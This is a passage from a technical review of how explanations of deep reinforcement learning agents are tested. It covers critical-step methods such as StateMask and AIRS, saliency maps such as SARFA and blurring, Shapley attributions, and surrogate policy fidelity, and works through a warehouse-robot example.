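Guo and colleagues look for critical steps by fitting a model to recorded episodes. The model predicts the final reward from an episode's states and actions, so it needs no access to the agent's network. It gives each step a value using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here captures how steps resemble one another within and across episodes. The predicted reward is a weighted sum of these values, and a step's weight is its importance.

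The basic version gives each time step the same weight in every episode, so step 40 has the same weight even if the robot reaches the ledge at step 40 in one episode and at step 55 in another. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate strongly with those that are generally important across episodes. They also describe a variant that calculates separate weights for each episode.

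Yu and colleagues built AIRS to explain single episodes from the start. Their model predicts the final reward r as

r = Σ θ(xᵢ) · g(xᵢ) + b,

where xᵢ summarises the episode up to step i, g turns this summary into a number, θ gives the step's weight and b is a constant. Both θ and g are neural networks, so the weights can change from episode to episode. A penalty during training keeps them similar for similar episodes, and a filter discards steps whose states have little correlation with the reward.

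Both methods share a weakness because a step can predict the outcome without having caused it. For example, a step in which the robot is already in mid-air below the ledge perfectly predicts the loss of 10 points, but no action at that step could have saved the robot. A model that put all its weight on that step would predict the loss very well without identifying the earlier step that caused it.

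Accurate prediction is poor evidence that a classifier's importance scores are right. The supplement to *EDGE* reports training classifiers on 21,500 to 31,900 episodes per game. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one simulated humanoid tries to run past another, all of them predicted the winner with about 99 percent accuracy, although they assign importance in quite different ways. The supplement separately measures how well the scores explain the fitted model and how well they match the agent. An explanation could do well on the first measure and still be wrong about the agent.

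### StateMask

Cheng and colleagues let their method interact with the agent's environment instead of relying on recordings. As described earlier, the method leaves the agent itself unchanged and trains a second network, the mask network, to randomise the agent's actions wherever this barely affects the reward. In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball flies towards the opponent, but a random move just before the ball reaches the agent's paddle will probably lose the point. The mask network should learn to randomise only the first kind of move. The less likely it is to randomise the agent's action in a state, the more important that state is.

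The objective is to minimise

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|,

where η is the expected total reward. By itself, this has a trivial solution. A mask network that never interferes leaves the reward exactly as it was, and it treats every step as equally critical. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a sparsity constraint, which requires the network to randomise at least a certain share of the actions. In practice they give it a bonus for each randomised action, multiplied by a weight w.

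However, they set w to zero in five of their ten games, so the objective did not rule out the trivial solution there. They report that w hardly affected fidelity in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, the two games where they varied it, and that a positive w led the network to randomise more steps.

The absolute value in the objective also matters because, without it, the mask network would be trained only to maximise reward. If the agent makes mistakes, the network could raise the reward by replacing the mistaken actions with random ones, and the steps that caused the agent to fail would then look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues tested the objective without the absolute value on half-trained and weaker agents in four games and found that its explanations had poor fidelity.

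Their later method, RICE, nevertheless uses an objective close to the one they had rejected. It maximises the masked agent's reward and adds a bonus for each randomised action. Cheng and colleagues justify this objective in *RICE* by assuming that in every state a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. Under that assumption, masking can't raise the expected reward, so the absolute value is unnecessary.

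The assumption fails for the robot that turns right at the ledge. This matters because RICE is meant to repair imperfect agents, which are the most likely to have such states. In the RICE paper's experiments, though, the method's fidelity was comparable to StateMask's, and training took 16.8 percent less time on average. The agents may have had few such states, or the test may have missed them.

### The results

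Cheng and colleagues evaluated StateMask in ten environments, including pole balancing, Connect 4, StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu. They first checked whether the masked agent performed as well as the original. Across 500 episodes per agent, the masked agent's reward differed from the original's by 5.17 percent on average, ranging from 0.00 percent in the pole-balancing game to 14.98 percent in DouDizhu. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many actions the network randomised, because a network that never interfered would produce a difference of zero in every game.

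The fidelity test used explanations of 500 episodes per agent and tested the top 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of steps. StateMask had the highest score in all ten games at every setting. It also came first in a repeat of the test on weaker agents in four games.

The size of the advantage is clearer in a related experiment, in which the researchers attacked each agent at the 10 percent of steps that an explanation method ranked highest and measured how far its win rate fell. In Pong, the win rate fell by 84.9 percentage points with StateMask, 63.0 with EDGE, 36.2 with LazyMDP, and 0.4 with a method that ranks each state by its value, the return the agent expects from there. LazyMDP ranks states by the gap between the best and the average Q-value.

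The last of these, ranking states by value, is a weak baseline because a state's value doesn't show whether the choice of action matters. The warehouse robot's expected score is 10.0 points in the corridor, 9.0 beside the ledge and 8.0 at the door, so this ranking would put the harmless corridor first. Cheng and colleagues attribute the method to the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm and to Huang and colleagues, but both use differences between Q-values. LazyMDP is closer to what Huang and colleagues proposed, but several of the agents did not output Q-values, so the researchers had to approximate them. StateMask's lead over LazyMDP may partly reflect poor estimates.

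EDGE, AIRS, StateMask and RICE also have overlapping authors, so agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Problems with the test

StateMask learns by randomising actions, and the test also randomises actions to score it. The other methods learn to predict rewards or rely on Q-values, so only StateMask's training closely resembles the test. This doesn't make its scores wrong, because if a critical step is one where random actions change the outcome, it is sensible to search for such steps directly. But the scores mostly confirm that the mask network learned its task, and they can't show whether random actions are a good way to define a critical step.

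Even so, training differs from the test because the mask network can randomise many steps in one episode during training, whereas the test randomises a single stretch. Suppose the robot can turn into the correct aisle at either of two junctions. Randomising its actions at one junction does no harm, but randomising them at both makes it miss the aisle. The mask network can therefore randomise only one junction safely, so it marks the other as critical, although both matter equally. If the test then randomises only the marked junction, the reward hardly changes and the explanation gets a low score.

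The test also provides almost no information about steps the method missed. An explanation that marks the door but omits the ledge still scores well if random actions at the door worsen the outcome enough. For an operator who uses the explanation to decide when to watch the robot, omitting the ledge is the more serious error.

Cheng and colleagues' survey describes a complementary test, in which researchers disturb the steps that an explanation marks as non-critical and check that performance stays about the same. StateMask's reward error of 5.17 percent is a result of this kind. But the mask network is trained to minimise this error, and the StateMask paper does not report it for the competing methods, so the result doesn't show which method misses the fewest critical steps.

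The complementary test has a limitation too, because the effects of helpful and harmful steps can cancel out. For example, the robot might make a mistake in one aisle, where a random action would gain 6 points on average, and act correctly at a door, where a random action would lose 6 points (illustrative figures). If the mask network randomises both steps, the expected reward stays the same and the network receives its bonus for both. Both steps then count as non-critical, although randomising either one alone would change the expected reward by 6 points. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in *StateMask* that their method may miss important steps that offset each other.

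The random actions used in these tests are rarely the errors that a working robot makes, a limitation shared by most measures of criticality. Random actions may be disastrous at a step that the agent has mastered. They may also seem harmless at a step where the agent often makes a small error with serious consequences, because few of them reproduce that error.

Another problem is that long stretches of random actions can ruin an episode wherever they begin. Yu and colleagues saw this in simulated driving and in selfish mining, where a cryptocurrency miner withholds newly found blocks to gain an unfair advantage. When they randomised up to 30 percent of the steps in driving or up to six steps in mining, the RRD of every method, including AIRS, fell below 1. They suggest that such tasks can't tolerate a long series of random actions, whether or not the steps are critical, and recommend explaining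 single steps or short stretches.

The StateMask experiments show a similar effect in StarCraft II. Attacks on 10 percent of steps lowered the win rate by 70 to 83 points, depending on the method, while attacks on 30 percent lowered it by 97 points for all four methods. In a fragile task, a test that uses the top 30 or 40 percent of steps may therefore fail to separate good explanations from bad ones.

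### Retraining from the critical steps

If an explanation has found the steps where an agent goes wrong, extra training at those steps should improve the agent. This test gives a different kind of evidence because its result depends on what the agent learns rather than on the damage from random actions.

Cheng and colleagues rewound episodes to the start of the critical stretch and continued the agent's training from there. In the four games in StateMask's main results, this raised win rates by 1.87 percentage points in Pong, 2.42 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, 2.40 in Connect 4 and 0.47 in DouDizhu. Each of the three competing methods gave smaller gains, but agents that already played well had little room to improve with any method.

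Weaker agents improved much more, and the choice of explanation seemed to matter less for them. In the board game Breakthrough, retraining guided by StateMask raised a half-trained agent's win rate by 69.0 points, while the other three methods raised it by 65.8 to 68.8 points. Most of the gain probably came from the additional training. To measure the explanation's contribution, researchers would need to restart the same training from randomly chosen steps and compare the results.

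The RICE experiments compare training from critical states with training from randomly chosen states. RICE starts some training episodes from the most critical state of a recorded run and others from the ordinary beginning, and it rewards the agent for exploring unfamiliar states. The table shows the final reward in five of the eight main tasks. The "Critical starts only" column uses StateMask's retraining procedure, and the last two columns use RICE's procedure with randomly chosen states and critical states, respectively. In network defence the rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

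| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Critical starts only | Mixed starts, random states | Mixed starts, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (a simulated hopping robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Selfish mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Malware mutation | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

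Comparing the last two columns is the fairest way to judge the explanation, because only the choice of states differs between them. In driving, the reward was 17.0 with critical states and 11.7 with random ones, which is good evidence that the mask network found states worth practising. In Hopper, the difference was 15 points, less than the standard deviation of 39 for the random states, so it may well be due to chance.

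The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the training procedure. "Critical starts only" uses the same explanation as the last column, but it left the agent worse than before in network defence and driving. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which the agent adapts too closely to the few states it practises. Guo and colleagues had proposed another way to repair an agent, which stores better actions for critical steps in a lookup table. When Cheng and colleagues tried it in Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shoot-out between two simulated humanoids, it did not improve the win rate with any of the four explanation methods. Judged by this result alone, all four would seem worthless.

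If retraining doesn't improve the agent, that doesn't prove the steps were unimportant, either. Cheng and colleagues point out in *RICE* that an agent may already have learned the best action in a critical state, so further practice there achieves little. The narrow door decides whether the robot delivers its parcel, but a robot that always goes left there has nothing more to learn at the door. Retraining therefore measures how useful an explanation is to a developer with a particular training procedure, and it gives only indirect evidence about which steps decided the outcome.

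Yu and colleagues used AIRS to repair an agent more directly. In selfish mining, they took the five states that AIRS selected most often and made the agent act randomly in one of them at a time. Acting randomly raised the average reward for two of the states, by 0.187 and 0.271, and lowered it for the other three. They then had the agent act randomly in both of the states where this had helped, which raised the reward by 0.301 without retraining. The experiment distinguishes states where the agent was making a mistake from states where it was doing well, which neither the fidelity score nor the RRD does.

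They also used AIRS to retrain a driving agent, whose success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent over 500 test episodes. They report a comparison only with the agent before retraining, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of steps contributed to the improvement.

### Outcomes and reasons

These tests measure how the agent's actions affect the outcome, not why the network chose them. StateMask needs only the agent's observations and actions. Suppose two warehouse robots behave identically in every state they meet, including those they reach after random actions, but one network reacts to the yellow tape and the other to the drop. The mask network would mark the same steps for both, and their fidelity scores would differ only by chance. To predict what each robot will do when the tape wears away, a developer would need a different explanation and a different test.

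The survey in *StateMask* instead measures how well explanations match people's intuition. Cheng and colleagues recruited 41 people, of whom 20 percent had never heard of explainable reinforcement learning and 29 percent were experts or had published in the field. The participants watched videos of Kick-And-Defend in which each of four methods highlighted its critical steps, and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. When the agent was near-optimal, 71 percent chose StateMask, and 59 percent did when the agent was weaker. Both figures are well above the 25 percent expected from random choice.

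Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask helps people understand the agent's policy better than the other methods do. But the participants did not have to predict what the agent would do, find a fault or decide when to overrule it. Their answers show that they found StateMask's highlights the most plausible of the four. Most people who know football expect the kick to matter and would probably prefer an explanation that highlights it, whether or not it decided that episode.

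An explanation can also be valuable because it conflicts with intuition. Yu and colleagues examined an agent that attacks a simulated computer network and tries to take control of every machine. In one failed episode, the agent got stuck attacking machines it already controlled, and AIRS marked an unremarkable step in the middle as the most critical. When the researchers replaced the agent's action at that step with a random one and let it continue, it took over the whole network. These findings led them to two errors in the reward function of Microsoft's CyberBattleSim simulator, which Microsoft acknowledged. An explanation that highlighted this step might well have lost in a survey about intuition, because the step looked unremarkable.

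## Do saliency maps show what the network used when it chose the action?

Tests of step-level explanations can't distinguish a robot that steers by the yellow tape from one that steers by the drop. A saliency map might, because it is meant to show what the network responds to in a single observation. But researchers calculate these maps with different formulas, and when the robot is at the ledge, the formulas give conflicting results about whether the ledge matters at all.

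### How blurring produces a map

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed the blurring method described earlier for agents that play Atari games. They blurred round patches centred five pixels apart and measured how much each blur changed the network's scores for the actions. The saliency of a patch is

S = ½ ‖π(original) − π(blurred)‖²,

where π stands for the list of action scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The formula squares the change in each action's score, adds up the squares and halves the sum. Greydanus and colleagues preferred a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges and colours of its own.

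They made a second map the same way from the network's estimate of the state's value. In Breakout, the value map of a trained agent highlighted the corner of the wall where the agent digs a tunnel, while the action map highlighted the ball and the paddle. A reader who doesn't know which output a map refers to can easily misread it.

In Pong, blurring the agent's own paddle changed the action scores far more than blurring the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to one predictable opponent and was executing a fixed series of moves. Another possible reason is that the method blurs only the current frame, while these agents keep a memory of earlier ones. A network that has tracked the ball for some time may hardly need the latest frame, so a faint ball on the map doesn't mean that the agent could play without seeing the ball.

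### SARFA

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that such maps highlight too much. In their chess example, White's best move uses a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight it. Removing one black pawn makes a different bishop move attractive. Methods that count changes to all actions therefore highlight the pawn too, although it doesn't affect the value of the move the program chose.

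Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two numbers. The first measures specificity, which is how much the change affects the chosen action in particular:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â),

where s is the original state, s′ is the altered one, â is the chosen action and P is its softmax probability. If removing the queen lowers all the Q-values equally, the probabilities stay the same and Δp is zero.

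The second number, K, measures relevance. Puri and colleagues leave out the chosen action, apply softmax to the Q-values of the remaining actions in both states, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the results. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Then

K = 1 / (1 + D) and saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low whenever either is low. Removing the pawn changes how the other moves compare with one another, so D is large, K is small and the pawn appears fainter on the map.

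### The ledge under different formulas

Suppose the robot's Q-values for going left, straight and right are 9.0, 8.8 and −10.0, and hiding the ledge from its camera changes them to 9.1, 8.9 and 8.5 (illustrative figures). The robot still goes left, and the Q-value for left rises by only 0.1. But the Q-value for going right, the fatal action, is now almost as high as those for the safe actions. Under a softmax at T = 1, the probability of going right rises from about 0 to 0.23.

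The table shows how salient the ledge is under several formulas. Occlusion Sensitivity is an older method that covers patches with a plain colour and measures the output for the chosen action. The blurring formula here uses Q-values as the action scores.

| Quantity measured | Result for the ledge |
|---|---|
| Fall in the chosen action's Q-value (Occlusion Sensitivity) | −0.1 |
| Half the squared change in the best Q-value | 0.005 |
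| Half the sum of squared changes in all Q-values (blurring formula) | 171 |
| SARFA | 0.13 |
| Fall in the gap between left and right | 18.4 |

A test that measures only the chosen action's value misses the ledge, the feature that makes this state critical. SARFA gives the ledge a low saliency. Hiding it lowers the probability of going left from 0.55 to 0.42, so Δp is 0.13. It also changes how going straight compares with going right, which reduces K to 0.13. Without that change, K would be 1 and the saliency would be 0.23.

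Suppose a crate stands further down the aisle, and hiding it changes the Q-values to 9.0, 9.2 and −10.0. The crate affects only the choice between left and straight, where the wrong choice would lose at most 0.2 points. Its SARFA saliency is 0.18, so the map would show the crate more brightly than the ledge.

The relevance term lowers the ledge's saliency for the same reason that it removes the pawn from the chess map. Hiding either feature makes a rejected action look better. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. SARFA's map is a reasonable answer to "why left and not straight?", but someone investigating a near-accident at the ledge wants to know why the robot did or didn't go right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* that attributing only the chosen action to features doesn't explain why the agent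 preferred it to the alternatives. A simple remedy is to map the gap between the chosen action and a particular alternative, as in the last row of the table. Someone has to choose which alternative to compare, but in a critical state the disastrous action is often the obvious one.

### What Shapley values attribute

Perturbation methods usually hide one feature at a time. If the robot would recognise the ledge from either the tape or a railing, hiding one of them changes little, and both seem unimportant. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with such combinations. Imagine revealing the features of a state to the agent one by one. A feature's Shapley value is the average change that it causes when it joins the features already revealed, taken over all possible orders:

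φᵢ = E[ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where C is the set of features revealed before feature i, and v(C) is the quantity to be explained when only those features are known.

The meaning of the result depends on what v stands for. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) distinguishes three possibilities. If v is the probability of an action, the Shapley values measure each feature's contribution to the agent's decision. If v is the output of the value function, they measure each feature's contribution to a prediction. If v is the return that the agent obtains when it must act without the hidden features, they measure each feature's contribution to the agent's performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) calls these targets behaviour, predictions and outcomes, and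 argues that earlier work often confused them.

Their examples show that a feature can contribute very differently to the agent's action, the value and the agent's performance. In a small grid, going north is the best action in all four ordinary squares, and its value is 8 in the lower two and 9 in the upper two. Attributing the value gives the vertical coordinate a contribution of −0.5 in a lower square, although the agent would act the same way and earn the same reward without knowing the coordinate. In another example, an agent at a junction turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign contributes a lot to the action but nothing to the performance, because both routes are equally short.

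A third example is a critical state in noughts and crosses, where the agent must block its opponent or lose. An agent that plays perfectly always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value estimate is zero in every position and all nine squares receive a contribution of zero. Attributing the value would therefore produce a blank map, even though the agent's choice of move decides whether it loses.

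Shapley values also require a rule for filling in the hidden features. The widely used SHAP software draws them independently of the visible ones, which can create impossible scenes. Beechey and colleagues instead draw them from states that the agent visits and that match the visible features. This keeps the scenes realistic but can assign importance to features that the network ignores.

Suppose half of the robot's aisles have a ledge with tape and the other half have neither (illustrative figures again). The network responds only to the tape. It chooses left with probability 1 if there is tape and 0.5 if there isn't, which averages 0.75. With independent filling, revealing the drop leaves the probability at 0.75, so the tape gets credit for the whole 0.25 increase. With realistic filling, revealing the drop implies that there is tape, so revealing either one first raises the probability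 to 1. The tape and the drop get 0.125 each, although the drop has no effect on the network. A developer who wants to know what will happen when the tape wears away needs the answer from independent filling, even though it relies on scenes that don't yet exist in the warehouse.

Calculating the contributions exactly requires v for every subset of features, and 20 features have over a million subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore trains models to estimate the contributions, so that the framework can handle larger problems.

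### Planting a known cause

The most direct way to check a map is to give the network a known reason for its actions. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, which showed an expert agent's most probable action. They trained one group of agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames. A control group received random hints, so it had to rely on the game itself. All the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but in all three games, only the first group's saliency maps highlighted the hints.

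This is good evidence that blurring can reveal a strong shortcut, such as the robot's reliance on tape. It is weaker evidence about the other marks on a map, because the researchers knew the correct answer only for the hint pixels.

### Restoring the marked pixels

Agents in use don't have a planted cause to check a saliency map against, so researchers test the map by altering the image. In a deletion test, they hide the most salient pixels first and measure how quickly the network's output falls. In an insertion test, they start with the whole image hidden and restore the most salient pixels first. If the map is right, the output should recover quickly.

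In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) used insertion because deletion is too similar to how perturbation methods create their maps. They tested five methods on deep Q-networks for Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states from each game. At each step they restored 84 pixels, about 1.2 percent of the image, and recorded the network's output for its original action. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better.

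The test had four versions. The hidden pixels were either black or random, and the output was either the action's Q-value or its advantage, which is how much the action's value exceeds the state's overall value. The table shows average scores for some of the methods in Pac-Man. The RISE method hides many random combinations of patches.

| Map | Q-value, black pixels | Q-value, random pixels | Advantage, black pixels | Advantage, random pixels |
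|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black patches | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred patches | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches did far better than a random map when the test used black pixels, but worse when it used random pixels. Grey patches reversed the result. A researcher who ran only one version of the test could have concluded that the method was excellent or useless. The scores also varied widely between states. The score of 3.08, for instance, has a standard deviation of 3.2.

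No method did well in all four versions, even though Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and selected those that scored best on the same test. SARFA was generally best for the advantage, while Occlusion Sensitivity and RISE were better for the Q-value. This difference was visible in the maps. Most methods regularly highlighted the score display, which helps the network estimate how well the game is going, but SARFA did not highlight it in any of the maps the researchers inspected.

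For a critical state, the advantage is probably a better output to test than the Q-value. If the state's overall value is taken to be the average Q-value, going left at the ledge has an advantage of 6.4 points. Hiding the ledge reduces that advantage to about 0.3 but barely changes the Q-value of going left.

### Randomising the network's weights

If a saliency map shows what the network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo and colleagues developed a test of this for image classifiers in 2018, and Huber and colleagues applied it to their Atari agents. They replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers, drew a new map, and compared it with the original. Then they randomised the next layer as well, and so on through the network.

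Most of the maps changed considerably, but those from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when only the output layer was random. This is a serious fault, because the output layer has the most direct influence on the action. Covering the patches in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. But when Huber and colleagues replaced the method's formula with one that measures only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer. They think the original formula picks up a general disturbance in the outputs because it counts every action.

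LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses near one image, also seemed to fail on one of the three similarity measures. The likely reason is that LIME divides an image into the same segments whatever the network's weights are, and this measure is sensitive to the edges between segments.

The formula that did poorly in the test gives the ledge a saliency of 171, but the replacement gives it −0.1. A formula can depend strongly on the learned weights and still measure the wrong output for a critical state. Huber and colleagues use the test only to identify methods that don't work at all, which seems like the right use for it.

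### Comparing maps with experts' marks

Puri and colleagues compared their maps with human judgement. They asked three chess players rated above 2200, about master level, to mark the pieces that were important for the single correct move in each of 100 puzzles. A piece counted as important if most of the experts marked it. SARFA matched these judgements better than two earlier methods, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. This means that a randomly chosen important piece had higher saliency than a randomly chosen unimportant one about 92 percent of the time. The area stayed at 0.92 when the researchers first removed a random piece that the experts considered unimportant.

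Each puzzle has only one correct move, so these positions are critical in the sense that the best move is much better than the second-best. This makes the experiment the closest of these tests to an evaluation in critical states. But Huber and colleagues point out that it measures plausibility, because the experts marked what mattered to them rather than what the program used.

The program that SARFA explained was Stockfish 10, which is not a deep reinforcement learning agent but a chess engine that searches through possible moves and evaluates positions with hand-written rules. When removing a piece changes a very strong engine's evaluation, the change mostly reflects a fact about chess, which experts will tend to recognise. A flawed network could choose the right move for a bad reason, and a faithful map of that network should then differ from the experts' judgments. SARFA's maps also helped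 people solve chess puzzles, but this is evidence that the maps are useful, not that they show what the program used to choose its move.

The method removes pieces but never adds them, so it can't show that an empty square was important. This limitation matters in chess and probably elsewhere. In the warehouse, for example, a ledge may be dangerous because it has no barrier.

### Moving the objects instead of the pixels

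Even with an accurate map, the reader has to interpret what the highlighted region means to the agent. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers made these interpretations. They found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, in 11 papers from a set of 90. In all 46, researchers took the salient regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They reported further experiments for only 3 of the claims.

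Some of the claims could not be tested. One was that an agent in a submarine game had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues recommend that anyone making such a claim always state which object is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. They then tested three claims in versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them move objects and change the state of the game, so the altered frames were ones the game itself could draw. They used three kinds of saliency map, based on blurring, masking whole objects, and the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive it is to tiny changes in each pixel.

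According to the claim about Breakout, the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel in the wall and aims the ball at it. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Instead, it weakened when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and strengthened when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and the paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. This is evidence against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are, but it may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them. The experiment compared saliency maps and did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so part of the change could also come from the maps themselves.

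In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers changed only the displayed number, by resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. In all four cases the agent earned different rewards than in the normal game, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the three kinds of map, the reported correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were between −0.10 and 0.29.

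The agent played differently when only the digits changed, so the network must have used them, as the maps indicated. But the maps couldn't show how it used them, or which changes would cause it to fail. Likewise, a supervisor who sees the yellow tape highlighted on a map can't tell from it whether the robot will avoid the tape, follow it or stop at it.

The last claim is the most relevant to critical states because it concerns danger. Enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, blurring maps showed a modest relation between distance and saliency, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. Object maps showed no consistent relation. When the researchers themselves moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations for the blurring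 maps ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Only one of the five was statistically significant, so an operator could not have relied on these maps to highlight an approaching enemy.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might have learned but can't establish an explanation by themselves. Their results come from one training method and two games, so they don't show that every claim based on a map is wrong, but they do put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. For example, someone whose map highlights the tape at a ledge can propose that the robot avoids ledges by recognising their tape. They can test this by removing the tape from some ledges in a simulator, laying tape on floors without a drop, and watching where the robot drives.

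### Images unlike those in training

Hiding pixels creates images that the game or warehouse would never produce and that the network was not trained to handle. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's output for such images may not be meaningful. Huber and colleagues found signs of this problem in their tests, where agents sometimes gave a completely hidden image a higher value than the original.

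The robot's saliency map could depend on which patch is used to cover the drop. The network may process a black patch as a deeper drop, so the Q-value for going right stays near −10 and the ledge seems unimportant. It may process a grey patch as concrete floor, which raises the value to 8.5. Both results are calculated correctly, but each shows how the network responds to one particular alteration, and the reader of the map usually can't see which alteration was used.

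Editing the scene in a simulator avoids strange images but can change too much at once. If the developer replaces a ledge with ordinary floor, the tape, the railing and the shadow may disappear too. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. If the robot then behaves differently, the developer can tell that something about the ledge mattered, but not which feature.

### Averages over mostly harmless states

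None of these tests reports fidelity separately for critical and ordinary states. Huber and colleagues average over 1,000 states per game, and an average can hide a failure in critical states. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 1,000 states are beside a ledge. A method that scores 0.90 in the other 980 states and 0.10 at the ledge averages 0.884, so it would rank above a method that scores 0.88 everywhere.

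A result from Huber and colleagues hints that the best settings for a saliency method may differ between important and ordinary states. To save time, they looked for sets of 10 Pac-Man states that would give the same ranking of 28 versions of Occlusion Sensitivity as all 1,000 states did. Sets chosen by a variant of the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which selects important states, reproduced the full ranking less well than randomly chosen sets, unless the researchers also forced the states to be very different from one another. But the selected states were also similar to one another, which alone could explain the result.

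A critical state may also change how bright the whole map is. Greydanus and colleagues weakened their agents' memory by 1 percent and found the largest effect on the actions in Pong and Breakout just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that the network might be sensitive to any disturbance at such moments. If so, a bright map shows that the moment is critical, but not that the network used the highlighted features. Sorting the test states by true criticality and comparing each map with a random map within each group would separate general sensitivity from reliance on particular features. This would require a simulator, which the Atari experiments already have.

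### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that much of the disagreement about which explanations are faithful would remain even with a better test. They studied models that make single predictions, with letters explaining credit refusals as their main case, but their argument also applies to a single decision by an agent.

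Shanklin and colleagues show that eight existing criteria for judging explanations differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Two of the criteria are comprehensiveness, which requires the output to fall when the marked features are removed, and sufficiency, which requires the output to stay high when only those features are kept. Suppose a robot goes left whenever it detects tape or a warning lamp. Both are present, but the saliency map marks only the tape. Removing the tape changes nothing because the lamp is still there, so the map fails on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the tape still makes the robot go left, so the map does perfectly on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that these criteria can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite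 orders.

In their view, neither criterion is wrong. Highlighted features can mean "the output depends on these" or "these are enough to produce the output", and the purpose of the explanation has to determine which, because the highlights alone don't. They leave open whether the choice of what replaces a hidden feature is part of an explanation's meaning or only a detail of measurement. If it is a detail, black and random pixels should give similar results, and the Atari benchmark then shows that the measurements are unreliable. If it is part of the meaning, a map made with black patches describes only the network's response to black patches.

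In the ledge example, the meaning of a saliency map seems to depend partly on what replaces the drop in the image. A black patch is a reasonable way to test the effect of a dirty camera lens. To test whether the drop kept the robot from turning right, an investigator needs to replace the drop with ordinary floor, leave the tape in place, and measure the gap between the network's scores for left and right.

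## When can a simpler model, an altered scene or a written account stand in for the policy?

A saliency map can highlight a ledge, but the reader has to work out how the ledge affects the robot's actions. Surrogate policies, counterfactual states and written explanations each imply what the agent would do in other situations, so a reader could consult them instead of the network. Researchers can check whether relying on the explanation is safe by running the agent in those situations, but the result depends on how many are critical.

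### Counting agreements

The usual fidelity score for a surrogate policy is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the agent:

fidelity = (states where surrogate and agent choose the same action) / (all states tested).

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, used this score for surrogates of Atari agents. Their method extends SILVER, which other researchers had designed for tasks with two actions. It works as follows:

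1. A neural network reduces each game image to 16 numbers, and the researchers calculate how much each number contributes to the agent's decision, using Shapley values.
2. They sort the resulting lists of contributions into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For every pair of clusters, they find a state about equally close to both centres and ask the agent which action it takes there.
4. They fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to these states and actions.

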